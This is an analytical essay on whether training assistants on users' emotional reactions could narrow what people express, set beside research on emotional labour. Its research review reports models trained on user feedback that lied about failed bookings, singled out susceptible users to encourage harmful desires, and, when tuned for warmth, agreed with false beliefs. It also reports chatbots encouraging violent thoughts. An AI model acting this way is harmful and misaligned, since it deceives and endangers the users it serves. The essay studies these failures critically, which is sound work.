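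Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which many companies would not accept. For the short-sighted system, engagement rose with the penalty, from 5.71 to 6.20. The researchers designed the simulation so that a far-sighted system would benefit from changing preferences, so the results show that the method can detect and reduce steering, but they don't show that real recommenders steer this much. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a related safeguard that limits how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both in a single step and in total. Applying either idea to emotion would require estimating how a person's expression would have changed without the assistant.

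### Models that learned to target susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on those with especially good or bad ratings. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, bookings in which the booking tool failed, advice about risky actions, and political questions.

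When every simulated user gave good ratings to harmful replies, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, the model told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because admitting the error drew bad ratings. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded sound advice and only a small share rewarded encouragement of harmful desires. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful desires while giving the others sound advice. The susceptible users' backgrounds implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model also targeted them when the text did not include this information.

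The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the model had no later emotion to steer. It learned which replies worked best for different users based on their characters, not their moods. A model that can pick out 2% of users from hints in their background could presumably recognise sadness, which people often state outright, but the experiment did not test this. The advice conversations lasted two turns and come closer to steering. The model learned to play down the risks of harmful actions because simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

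The safeguards worked only partly. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and began talking users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

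Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies, so the 2% figure is not an estimate of how many real users would do so. The experiment does show that a small group can be enough to produce harmful behaviour. Such behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are old and small by the standards of December 2026.

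Later work found similar side effects from other kinds of approval. El and Zou (*Moloch's Bargain*, 2025) trained two models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. With one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what appealed to the simulated customers also appealed to humans.

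People may not notice when an assistant is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose an inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. This suggests that satisfaction ratings would be a poor way to detect steering. It is not evidence that training would create a hidden objective, because the experimenters supplied this one.

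Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and they saw little more harm than with one or two. Newer methods are better at accounting for a reply's later effects. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a simulated user whose emotional and cognitive states change during the conversation. For each candidate reply, they reset the simulator to the same state, let the conversation run for a few turns, and rewarded the reply for the improvement that followed. This applies the many-turn objective directly, and the user's initial mood still cancels out because every candidate starts from the same state.

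A horizon of two turns worked better than one or three. When the reward was instead the change from one turn to the next, the final emotion score fell from 88.9 to 83.2. A longer horizon captured more delayed effects but also more noise from later replies. Bo and colleagues aimed to help distressed people, and their reward also counted progress in thinking about the problem. When they rewarded emotional relief alone, the model remained empathetic but was weaker at skills such as clarifying and guiding. This is roughly the choice between asking and reassuring in the invented example. *EIBench* (2026) focuses more on the immediate effect, rewarding each turn that leaves a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, regardless of how the conversation ends.

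### Choosing models by who stays

Selection can create a bias even if each reply is chosen only for its effect on the user's next turn. Suppose an assistant has 500 cheerful users and 500 sad ones, and each user receives 1,000 replies. Cheerful users give three hearts each and sad users give half a heart on average, so the overall rate is 1.75 hearts per 1,000 replies. A new version treats sad users worse, and 300 of them leave. If the remaining users behave as before, the rate rises by 31%, to about 2.29, although no reply has improved. The total number of hearts falls from 1,750 to 1,600, so a company would release the new version if it judged by the rate but reject it if it judged by the total.

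Han and colleagues propose using P[Love], the predicted probability of a heart reaction, to decide which models to release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Scoring every model on the same prompts protects against this particular error, because a model cannot raise its score by driving users away. Their live test, however, measured hearts per prompt, which could rise if unhappy users wrote less. They do not report whether this happened.

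Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of selection with a news recommender. Users had different interests and became more or less loyal to the service depending on what it showed them. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of one type of user. The researchers had built these shifts into the simulation, so the informative result is that selecting the best performers sped them up. Rotating the learners, which had worked in the simpler test, did not work well here.

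Selection by itself would narrow the emotions expressed to an assistant without changing anyone's habits, because the sad users would simply be elsewhere.

### Objections to the argument

Most commercial training may optimise reward over only one turn, as Meta's did. If so, the two-turn calculation does not apply, though different best replies and selection remain possible. The choice of signal still matters, because a reward based on the user's next message, such as ARF-RLHF's, already measures later emotion. In the invented example, one-turn training favours asking if the reward is hearts, but favours reassuring, by 0.6 to 0.3, if the reward is whether the next message is cheerful.

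Other rewards may also restrain the assistant, but a standard preference reward might not. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that disempower the user, and sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing the replies that a standard preference model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering replies. That is reassuring about the standard reward, but a neutral reward would not counteract a second one that favoured such replies.

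Meta's safeguards were also looser than one would expect from the weights. Han and colleagues gave each reward its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness and safety rewards mostly applied to other conversations and did not count against a bad reply to an everyday message. They suggest that future training should optimise for hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. This would probably stop repeated goodbyes. It might help a sad user less if the helpfulness reward scores a reply that invites them to say more the same as one that politely closes the subject.

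A more serious objection is that a reward could favour distress. If unhappy users come back more often or write more, a company that rewards use has a reason to keep them unhappy. In the invented example, if a sad second turn earns 3.0 and a cheerful one 0.5, asking scores higher, 3.25 to 2.1, because it leaves more users sad.

Some evidence suggests that such a reward can favour certain emotions. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which relied mostly on simulated dialogues, rewarding longer user messages increased distress and produced rumination. Yet one combination of rewards with high predicted retention shortened users' messages by about two words and made users disclose less. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic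 interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average. These are correlations, and people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to write such messages. At Meta, by contrast, users who gave more hearts were more likely to return.

Which emotions the reward favours, if any, therefore depends on what it measures. Rewarding hearts and positive sentiment would tend to favour cheerful expression, while rewarding long messages or long conversations could favour distress or romantic attachment.

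## How assistants respond to praise, anger and distress

A matched-message test can show whether an assistant treats users differently depending on the emotion they express. A researcher writes one request, adds openings that express different emotions, and compares the replies. For example, a request for help with an email asking a landlord to fix the heating could follow "I'm in such a good mood today" or "I've been feeling really low lately". An assistant's wording is partly random, so the researcher has to send each version many times.

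The gap is then the difference between the average results:

treatment gap = average outcome with emotion A − average outcome with emotion B

The outcome can be anything that a researcher can count or score. Suppose an assistant receives the landlord request 100 times with each opening, and the (invented) results are as follows:

| Outcome | Sad opening | Cheerful opening | Treatment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
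| Emails without factual errors | 90% | 94% | −4 points |
| Average length of reply | 150 words | 180 words | −30 words |
| Replies with a follow-up question | 22% | 40% | −18 points |
| Replies that validate the user's feelings | 85% | 12% | +73 points |
| Refusals | 1% | 0% | +1 point |
| Referrals to a doctor or helpline | 30% | 0% | +30 points |

The gap in follow-up questions is unlikely to be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 31 points. The interval for the gap in accuracy includes zero, so the researcher would need more replies to tell whether sad users really got worse emails.

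Some differences in how assistants respond to emotion are reasonable. Most people who say they feel low would welcome sympathy, and a referral to support services could help someone in danger but irritate someone who only wants their heating fixed. The effect of a difference also depends on whether users notice it. A sad user would notice sympathy immediately but might never find out that an email the assistant drafted misstated the law.

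### Praise and anger towards the assistant

An experiment by Bernays and colleagues comes close to a matched-message test. Workers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) twice to improve a public statement for a toy company facing health complaints. They told it to feel proud of its answer in the praise condition and ashamed in the blame condition. Relative to a neutral tone, the treatment gap was 0.86 points for praise and 0.69 for anger. Answer length did not differ significantly between conditions, so raters were probably not just rewarding longer answers.

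The gap between praise and anger, which matters most for whether emotional expression narrows, was only 0.17. Answers improved less when an automated classifier rated the prompt as more neutral, although the correlation was weak (−0.21).

Participants wrote their own messages, so the requests were not identical. Someone trying to sound angry may also point out more faults in the draft, which gives the model more to fix. Bernays and colleagues accounted for prompt length, but that does not rule this out. The evidence on anger is also statistically fragile. The 131 participants supplied 268 observations, but the comparisons between pairs of conditions appear to treat these as independent. Anger's advantage over a neutral tone had a p-value of 0.036, which might not remain significant after a correction.

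Participants also asked whether the company should warn its customers if the warning could destroy the business and cost 200 jobs. GPT-4o's advice gave less weight to the public interest after anger than after a neutral tone (2.65 against 3.36), and less weight to the company's interests after blame (1.08 against 1.78). But the overall tests narrowly missed significance, and the paper's abstract and results section report different effects for anger and blame. These results therefore don't support strong conclusions about how anger changes moral advice.

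Raters found more hostility in later emails to a subordinate from participants who had blamed ChatGPT than from those who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21). The paper reports no such difference from the neutral group, so blame may have made people harsher or praise may have made them kinder.

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger before questions on mathematics, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and general reasoning. They did not change the questions themselves. They used GPT-4o to write most of the emotional sentences and allowed rude language. One angry opening was "I can't freaking believe we're even discussing this nonsense!"

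Emotional openings usually changed accuracy very little. On school mathematics problems, DeepSeek was right 95.42% of the time after a sad opening and 94.77% after an angry one, a difference of 0.65 points. Across four models, the largest change from the version without emotion was a fall of 1.8 points, when GPT-OSS received angry openings. Paraphrasing the questions reduced accuracy more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. Simply comparing angry users with calm ones could therefore make an effect of phrasing look like an effect of anger.

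Stronger language made little further difference on medical questions, and openings written by people and by GPT-4o gave similar results. Accuracy varied more on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, which worked better than using the same emotion every time. A user could hardly learn to do this from experience, because the most useful emotion changed from one question to the next.

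The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they used different tasks. A mathematics problem has one right answer however the user feels, whereas a public statement can improve in many ways, and its quality depends on a rater's judgement. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a rude user doesn't usually get worse answers to factual questions, but they tested single questions and measured only accuracy, so they would have missed any change in warmth or in the number of follow-up questions.

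### Mirrored emotions and abusive messages

*Illusions of Intimacy* found that companion chatbots mirror users' emotions, including negative ones. The study analysed more than 30,000 conversations from screenshots users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for eight emotions. When any of the eight rose in a user's message, it tended to rise in the chatbot's reply too. An increase of 0.3 in the user's score went with an increase in the reply's score of about 0.1 for joy, 0.05 for sadness and 0.03 for anger.

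This is evidence against a simple version of the worry about narrowing, in which chatbots reward joy and suppress all other emotions. A chatbot that answers anger with anger could make a user angrier. Overall, though, the chatbots expressed less anger and disgust than their users, more joy and optimism, and slightly more sadness.

A chatbot that shares a user's anger at their boss can get the same anger score as one that shouts back at the user. In one example, a user swore at a chatbot and it screamed back in rage. Some users might find this unpleasant and stop, while others might want that reaction. The screenshots probably overrepresent the second group, because people tend to post funny or shocking conversations.

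The chatbots rarely discouraged abuse. They played along with roughly 60–70% of highly sexual or violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and refused or deflected fewer than 10%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and its labels matched human ones only 61% of the time.

Some general-purpose assistants can now end a conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic gave this ability to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for rare cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, as a last resort after attempts to redirect the user have failed. The user can start a new conversation straight away. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly as a precaution in case AI models have welfare that matters. It instructed Claude not to use the feature when people might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

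Ending a conversation is about as large a difference in treatment as a user can experience. But the rule applies to abuse, and most anger is not abusive. It should not affect someone who is furious with their landlord or who complains sharply about a wrong answer. If the feature changes what people express, it will most likely reduce insults to the assistant, which is a much smaller change than a general decline in anger.

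### Sadness and warmer assistants

Sadness has a clearer effect on accuracy when developers have trained a model to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real conversations to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They trained five models on these replies, then compared each with its original version on factual and medical questions. Some questions included a statement that the user was sad, angry or happy.

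Warmth training increased errors by 7.43 percentage points on plain questions and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The treatment gap between sad and plain questions therefore worsened by about 4.5 points:

change in the gap = 11.9 − 7.43 ≈ 4.5

The increase in errors for angry and happy users did not differ significantly from the increase on plain questions. When users expressed admiration or deference towards the model, the increase was smaller, at 5.24 points.

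The warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs. In an example from the paper, a user says they have been feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and tells them they are right. Warmth training raised the error rate by 11 points when users stated a false belief, and by 12.1 points when they also expressed an emotion, a difference of only 1.1 points.

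Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so the training process itself probably did not cause the warm models' mistakes.

This gap could lead users to express either more emotion or less. Sad users get more sympathy and more errors, and the sympathy is much easier to notice, so they might well express more sadness even though it makes the answers worse. Users who notice their answers getting worse have a reason to hold their feelings back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who adopted a colder, more technical tone to discourage social pleasantries. These users expressed less emotion because the assistant was too accommodating.

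### Distress stated plainly or mentioned in passing

People in distress don't always say so directly. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models respond differently when someone mentions problems in passing. They wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with whatever was in the kitchen. The user gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, either all in the last message or one at a time throughout. One of the milder signs was "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

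Community mental health support workers decided how strongly an assistant should respond in each of nine scenarios. In most of them, the workers expected more than a gentle suggestion to seek support, and in the most serious ones they expected the assistant to deal with the user's safety before the task. Spreading the signs out changed their expectations in only one scenario, and for only one of the two workers who set the standard. It changed the models' replies much more:

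| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |

Some replies that missed the standard still showed concern. When the signs were spread out, GPT-5.5 suggested some form of support in 71% of conversations, though usually less firmly than the workers wanted. Grok 4.3 was more dismissive, and 57% of its replies did not acknowledge the user's distress.

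These models treat a passing remark about poor sleep very differently from a message full of problems. Users who learn this might stop mentioning such things in passing, because it has no effect, or start describing their distress more fully. When the signs of distress appeared together, Claude Opus 5 put the user's safety before the task in 92% of conversations. That could protect someone in danger, but it might also lead a person who just wants a recipe to say less next time. Peart and colleagues scripted the user's messages in advance, so their test can't show how people would react.

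They also ran the models without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and with reasoning turned off, so the versions people use every day may behave differently. They scored how protective each reply was of the user but not how kind it was, so a clumsy referral and a tactful one would get the same score.

In real conversations, chatbots have responded to some kinds of distress very differently from others. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. Chatbots often acknowledged the feelings behind suicidal thoughts (66% of cases) and violent thoughts (60%). But they discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of the suicidal cases, and discouraged violence in only 17% of the violent ones. They encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases. The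 samples were small (69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones) and the messages were not matched, so these figures are at best a rough guide to how differently chatbots treat the two.

The same study found that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages contained a reflective summary, which restates what the user has said to signal understanding. In *When Good Design Becomes the Problem*, Kim suspects that this behaviour narrows people's emotions. Kim cites earlier research suggesting that searching for a word for an emotion helps people regulate it, and points out that a chatbot carries on after reflecting someone's words instead of waiting as a therapist does.

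The 36.3% figure does little to support this idea. It covers every chatbot message in the logs, including long discussions of faster-than-light travel and conscious machines, so it doesn't show how often chatbots summarised emotions or whether they summarised sadness more often than joy. All 19 people showed signs of delusional thinking, and about 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o, so the rate may not apply to ordinary users or newer models.

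Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) followed up with *DelusionEval*, which replayed parts of 18 participants' conversations to a range of models. Every model was less sycophantic than the original chatbots, but each still showed at least one of the behaviours tested. Part of the improvement may come from the researchers' deliberate selection of harmful conversations, since even GPT-4o behaved better when they ran it again.

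### Rerouting emotional conversations

ChatGPT has passed some emotional messages to a different model, as well as changing its tone. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced on 2 September that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen another model. OpenAI said this was because reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

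By the end of the month, the system covered more than acute distress. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". It decided this for each message separately, and ChatGPT would say which model was active only if the user asked. According to a user's technical analysis reported by the technology news site The Decoder, even harmless emotional or personal messages often went to a stricter model. Some users found the switching patronising and objected to not being told about it.

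The complaints became part of a campaign to keep GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts with the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 57,419 that were clear enough to classify, 7.9% were mainly about rerouting, safety mechanisms and other changes to how the model behaved. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, whose owners had chosen to join a public campaign, so they don't show how many ChatGPT users disliked the rerouting. Wu did not examine whether people began leaving emotional language out of their messages to avoid being rerouted, which would be more direct evidence of narrowing.

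Users may also misidentify what has changed when one model replaces another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, running each scenario five times per model. Empathy scores did not differ between the models, although users often complained that GPT-4o's successors had lost empathy. The models differed instead in how they balanced caution and engagement. This suggests that people can experience extra caution as coldness, though the study tested the models separately, so it does not measure the effect of switching partway through a conversation.

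OpenAI also updated the default model itself on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 mental health experts helped the company teach the model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional care, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI says this reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. That figure measures the quality of replies to people in distress. Measuring a treatment gap would also require sending the same requests without the distress.

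### Where a treatment gap can come from

OpenAI built the rerouting system for safety, and some users hated it, but it could still discourage emotional messages. Training on users' heart reactions would more likely have worked against the system. Models can also learn a similar gap in how they respond to emotion from the human conversations in their pretraining data.

Telling a model to be warm can make it less accurate, even without further training. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of their warmth study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher gave this instruction to two of the original models. The effects were weaker and less consistent than those of training, but errors still rose by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

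Peart and colleagues suggest that AI companies' guidelines might explain why the Claude models responded more strongly to scattered signs of distress. Anthropic asks Claude to share information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it, whereas OpenAI tells its models never to override what the user or developer has asked for. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the companies' models differ in many other ways.

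None of these studies compares an assistant before and after training on users' emotional reactions. Meta published only one example of a reply to an unhappy user, which is too little to estimate a gap. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare models before and after training and found that the gap for sad users grew, but they trained the models to imitate rewritten replies, not on users' reactions.

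## Emotional labour under customer ratings

Nobody knows whether users would adapt to an assistant that responds better to some emotions than to others, but service workers have faced a comparable pressure for decades. Their employers want them to show particular emotions, and customers' opinions can affect whether they keep their jobs.

In 1979 Hochschild used the term "emotion work" for trying to change what one feels, such as trying to be grateful for an unwanted present. In *The Managed Heart*, Hochschild (1983) studied emotion work in paid jobs, where she called it emotional labour. Jobs that demand it involve contact with the public, in person or by voice. They require the worker to produce a feeling in someone else, such as trust or fear, and they let the employer control the worker's emotional behaviour through training and supervision. Hochschild estimated that about a third of American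 workers had such jobs.

Workers can meet the demand through surface acting, which changes only the emotion they show, or deep acting, which changes the emotion they feel. A waiter who smiles at a customer he dislikes is surface acting. If he imagines that the customer has had terrible news, so that he has less need to fake the smile, he is deep acting.

### Warm flight attendants and harsh bill collectors

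Hochschild sat in on classes at Delta Airlines, where a pilot told trainee flight attendants: "Smile. Really smile. Really lay it on." Most of the training went beyond smiling to deep acting. Trainers asked attendants to treat the cabin as their own living room and troublesome passengers as children in need of attention. If this failed, attendants could fall back on surface acting, such as using the passenger's name or saying "I know just how you feel" about a missed connection.

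The training treated anger as a problem for attendants to solve in themselves, and treated causes such as crew size as fixed. Delta also discouraged attendants from venting to an angry colleague in the galley. Some attendants still took out their anger by crunching ice, and one pretended to trip and spilled a Bloody Mary over a passenger who had racially abused her colleague. The cheerfulness could also continue after work. An attendant at another airline found that she kept giggling and chattering after long trips and could not relax.

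Bill collectors had to do the opposite. Their employers encouraged them to think of debtors as loafers and cheats, so that sympathy would not get in the way. One boss asked a new collector, "Can't you get madder than that?" When a debtor complained about a call from another collector, the collector got a laugh and a pat on the back. A third collector believed most debtors were honest, but expected to be fired if the boss found out.

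Emotional labour narrows the emotions workers show towards whatever the employer wants, which need not be cheerfulness. A bill collector who is too friendly, for example, is doing the job badly. Similarly, an assistant's training rewards could favour distress as well as joy. Flight attendants and bill collectors are pushed in opposite directions, which preserves some variety between them, but a single assistant could put the same pressure on everyone who uses it.

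Hochschild chose atypical workplaces to show how far emotional demands on workers could go. She picked Delta partly because it emphasized service more than other airlines did and its attendants had no union, and the collection agency she studied was openly aggressive. Her interviews and observations are good evidence of what employers asked for and how workers coped, but she did not measure how much the workers' emotional range changed.

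### Passengers as supervisors

Delta had only 29 supervisors for its 2,000 flight attendants in Atlanta in 1980, so it relied on passengers to report what happened on flights. Staff called letters of complaint "onions" and letters of praise "orchids". Both went into an attendant's personnel file, and supervisors used them to punish or reward the attendant. United's passenger surveys covered whether attendants seemed sincere and enjoyed their jobs, and the airline sent attendants the results.

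In 1982, the supermarket chain Winn-Dixie had cashiers at six stores wear dollar bills pinned to their uniforms. A customer who did not get a friendly greeting and a sincere thank-you was supposed to receive a dollar. Cashiers who gave away too many could expect a lecture from the boss.

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *A Case Study of Uber's Drivers*, describe passengers as middle managers because their ratings helped determine whether a driver could continue working. At the time of the study, drivers needed an average of about 4.6 stars out of 5 to stay on the app, though the threshold varied by city. Uber usually averaged ratings from a driver's last 500 rated trips, but some drivers received deactivation notices after low ratings on their last 25 or 50.

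One unhappy passenger affects a driver's average much more when the driver has made few trips. If all the other ratings are five stars, it takes 51 one-star ratings to bring a 500-trip average below 4.6, but only three to do the same over 25 trips. Four-star ratings, which many passengers would consider good, can also put a driver at risk, because the average falls below 4.6 if more than 40% of passengers give four stars and the rest give five.

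Uber drivers responded to passenger ratings by offering bottled water and phone chargers, and by trying to guess from a passenger's manner whether they wanted to talk. Rosenblat and Stark argue that drivers performed this emotional labour in exchange for ratings instead of tips. Uber also sent drivers messages about the behaviour that passengers rated highly. The company called these suggestions, but some drivers believed they had to follow them.

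Raval and Dourish (2016), in *Standing Out from the Crowd*, interviewed 18 drivers and surveyed 121. To protect their ratings, drivers put up with rudeness and racial slurs, and avoided any subject that might cause disagreement, including films, music and sport. Nearly half gave the rating system the lowest possible mark as a way of building trust. One complained that some passengers marked drivers down for talking too much and others for seeming to ignore them, while the driver saw only that somebody had given fewer than five stars. Such vague feedback makes it hard to learn which emotion to show. Drivers may learn to be bland because blandness is less likely to offend.

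The two studies give different impressions of whether ratings make drivers alike. Rosenblat and Stark argue that drivers had to provide a uniform experience to get good ratings. Raval and Dourish also describe drivers who tried to be memorable, including one who dressed as Batman and another who told passengers how she had lost her government job. When a new driver wondered why his friendliness and free mints had not helped his ratings, a more experienced one replied that "always being cheerful looks fake". Drivers can earn good ratings through sincerity or novelty as well as cheerfulness, and they can reasonably disagree about which works best.

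Drivers also took their complaints elsewhere. Some Facebook groups for drivers discouraged venting, while others, such as "Uber Disgruntled Rideshare Drivers", existed largely for it. A researcher who recorded only what drivers said in their cars would probably find a narrower range of emotion than the same people expressed over a whole day. The same could be true of someone who is always pleasant to an assistant but complains about it to friends. Neither study measured drivers' emotional range. Raval and Dourish also recruited through the Facebook groups, whose members may care more about ratings than most drivers do.

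Taxi drivers are a useful comparison because they had to please passengers long before the apps existed. McGregor interviewed taxi and Uber drivers and found that Uber drivers had more flexible work but faced greater demands for emotional labour. The app also changed how drivers found customers and chose routes, so ratings may not explain the whole difference.

### What surface and deep acting cost

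*On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (Hülsheger and Schewe, 2011) combined 95 studies of emotional labour. Surface acting, and the mismatch between what workers feel and what the job requires, correlated with signs of poor wellbeing at 0.39 to 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that either measure accounts for roughly 15–23% of the variation in workers' wellbeing, which is a lot for one aspect of a job. Deep acting correlated only weakly with poor wellbeing, and at 0.37 with customer satisfaction.

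Other reviews found broadly similar results. A meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, accepted in 2011, found harmful consequences when workers displayed emotions they did not feel, but not when their displayed and felt emotions matched. *Persona-mediated dissociation* cites a more recent meta-analysis that linked surface acting to depression, anxiety and insomnia but found no consistent link between deep acting and poor mental health.

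These are correlations, and exhaustion may be partly a cause of surface acting as well as a result. *Emotional Labor and Burnout among Teachers* (2021) describes a study in which teachers turned to surface acting once they began to feel exhausted. People who are worn out may only have the energy to fake a smile.

Display rules are not necessarily harmful either. In *The relationship among emotion regulation, emotional labor, and job burnout in clinical nurses* (2026), burnout correlated at 0.71 with surface acting and −0.48 with deep acting. Nurses whose jobs put more demands on their emotional expression tended to have less burnout (−0.34). This is a single sample, but it fits the idea that pretending strains people more than the rule itself does.

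Wellbeing is therefore an unreliable measure of whether emotions have narrowed. A worker who fakes cheerfulness narrows only the display and may feel worse for it. A worker who comes to feel cheerful through deep acting narrows both feeling and display, but may still report good wellbeing in a survey. If users adapted to an assistant in this second way, a study that measured only distress could miss the larger change.

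### Four conditions that assistant users rarely face

Ratings put pressure on the person being rated. A user who gives a reply a heart is like a passenger rating a driver, so the pressure falls on the assistant. Meta's chatbot, for example, became more cheerful when trained on hearts. Hochschild observed that airline passengers felt entitled to show their irritation because they had bought a ticket, while flight attendants had to hide theirs. By this reasoning, rating an assistant should leave users freer to express themselves.

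Any pressure on users has to come from how the assistant treats them, and most of the conditions that make emotional labour so demanding are weak or absent:

| Condition | Ride-hailing drivers | Assistant users |
|---|---|---|
| A known rule | Company messages describe what passengers like | Usually none |
| A visible rating | An average score and weekly reports | No score for the user |
| A penalty | Loss of access to work | At most, a worse or unwanted reply |
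| Difficulty in leaving | Loss of income | Usually little |

A few assistants have known rules, such as Claude's for ending abusive conversations and ChatGPT's for rerouting conversations with distressed users. Someone who has read about them could adjust their messages in advance, but most users have probably never heard of them.

People can feel this kind of pressure without being paid. Uber's drivers rate their passengers too, and *Shaping Emotional Labor Practices in the Sharing Economy* (2020) includes passengers and guests, as well as drivers and hosts, among the people who behave in socially desirable ways to make a shared ride or home-stay go well. A passenger who makes polite conversation to protect their rating is closer to an assistant user than a driver is. But the passenger knows the driver will rate them, and might be reluctant to offend a person sitting a few feet away.

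The penalty is also much smaller for assistant users. A driver who snaps at passengers can lose their livelihood, whereas a user who snaps at an assistant will often get the same answer. The penalty may not fall on negative emotion, since anger worked almost as well as praise in the experiment by Bernays and colleagues.

The ability to leave varies more from person to person. Rosenblat and Stark suggest that Uber's power matters more to drivers who depend on it for their main income than to those who drive as a hobby. Someone who uses an assistant for recipes can switch to a cookbook, but an employee may have to use the assistant their company provides. If the company also records the employee's tone and uses it in appraisals, the rule, the rating and the penalty can all return. This would be emotional labour in Hochschild's full sense, with software doing some of the supervision.

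For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions. Participants saw it as a deep violation of privacy, and their answers suggested that workers might fake the expected emotions to keep their real ones private. The software would then encourage surface acting, which makes its readings unreliable. The study identifies a plausible motive for hiding emotion, but its sample is too small to show how many workers would do so.

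### Looking after a chatbot's feelings

Companion chatbots can put pressure on users even when no boss or rating is involved. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit community for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika and felt that they had to attend to its needs and emotions.

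Ordinary users come closest to emotional labour when they hold back criticism because they believe it would hurt a chatbot. Hochschild would call this emotion work, because it is unpaid. The belief gives users a display rule, or a norm about which emotions to show, and the chatbot's apparent hurt is a mild penalty for breaking it. Attachment can also make it difficult to stop using the chatbot.

It is less clear that looking after a chatbot narrows what people express. A user might hide boredom or anger but show more concern, guilt and tenderness than before. The posts came from people who chose to write about their mental health in public, so they cannot be used to estimate how common the experience is. The study also did not test whether training on users' emotional reactions had produced the chatbot's apparent needs. People may attribute feelings to a chatbot simply because it talks like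 someone who has them.

### Speaking more freely to a machine

The strongest evidence against the comparison with service work is that people sometimes show more emotion when they believe no person is judging them. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014), in *It's only a computer*, had an animated character conduct health-screening interviews. They told some participants that a computer controlled the character and others that a person did. Those who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves and less effort to make a good impression, and they displayed sadness more intensely.

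These participants did less surface acting, whereas customer ratings make drivers do more of it. The result is also directly about displayed emotion, unlike results from studies that only count how many facts people reveal.

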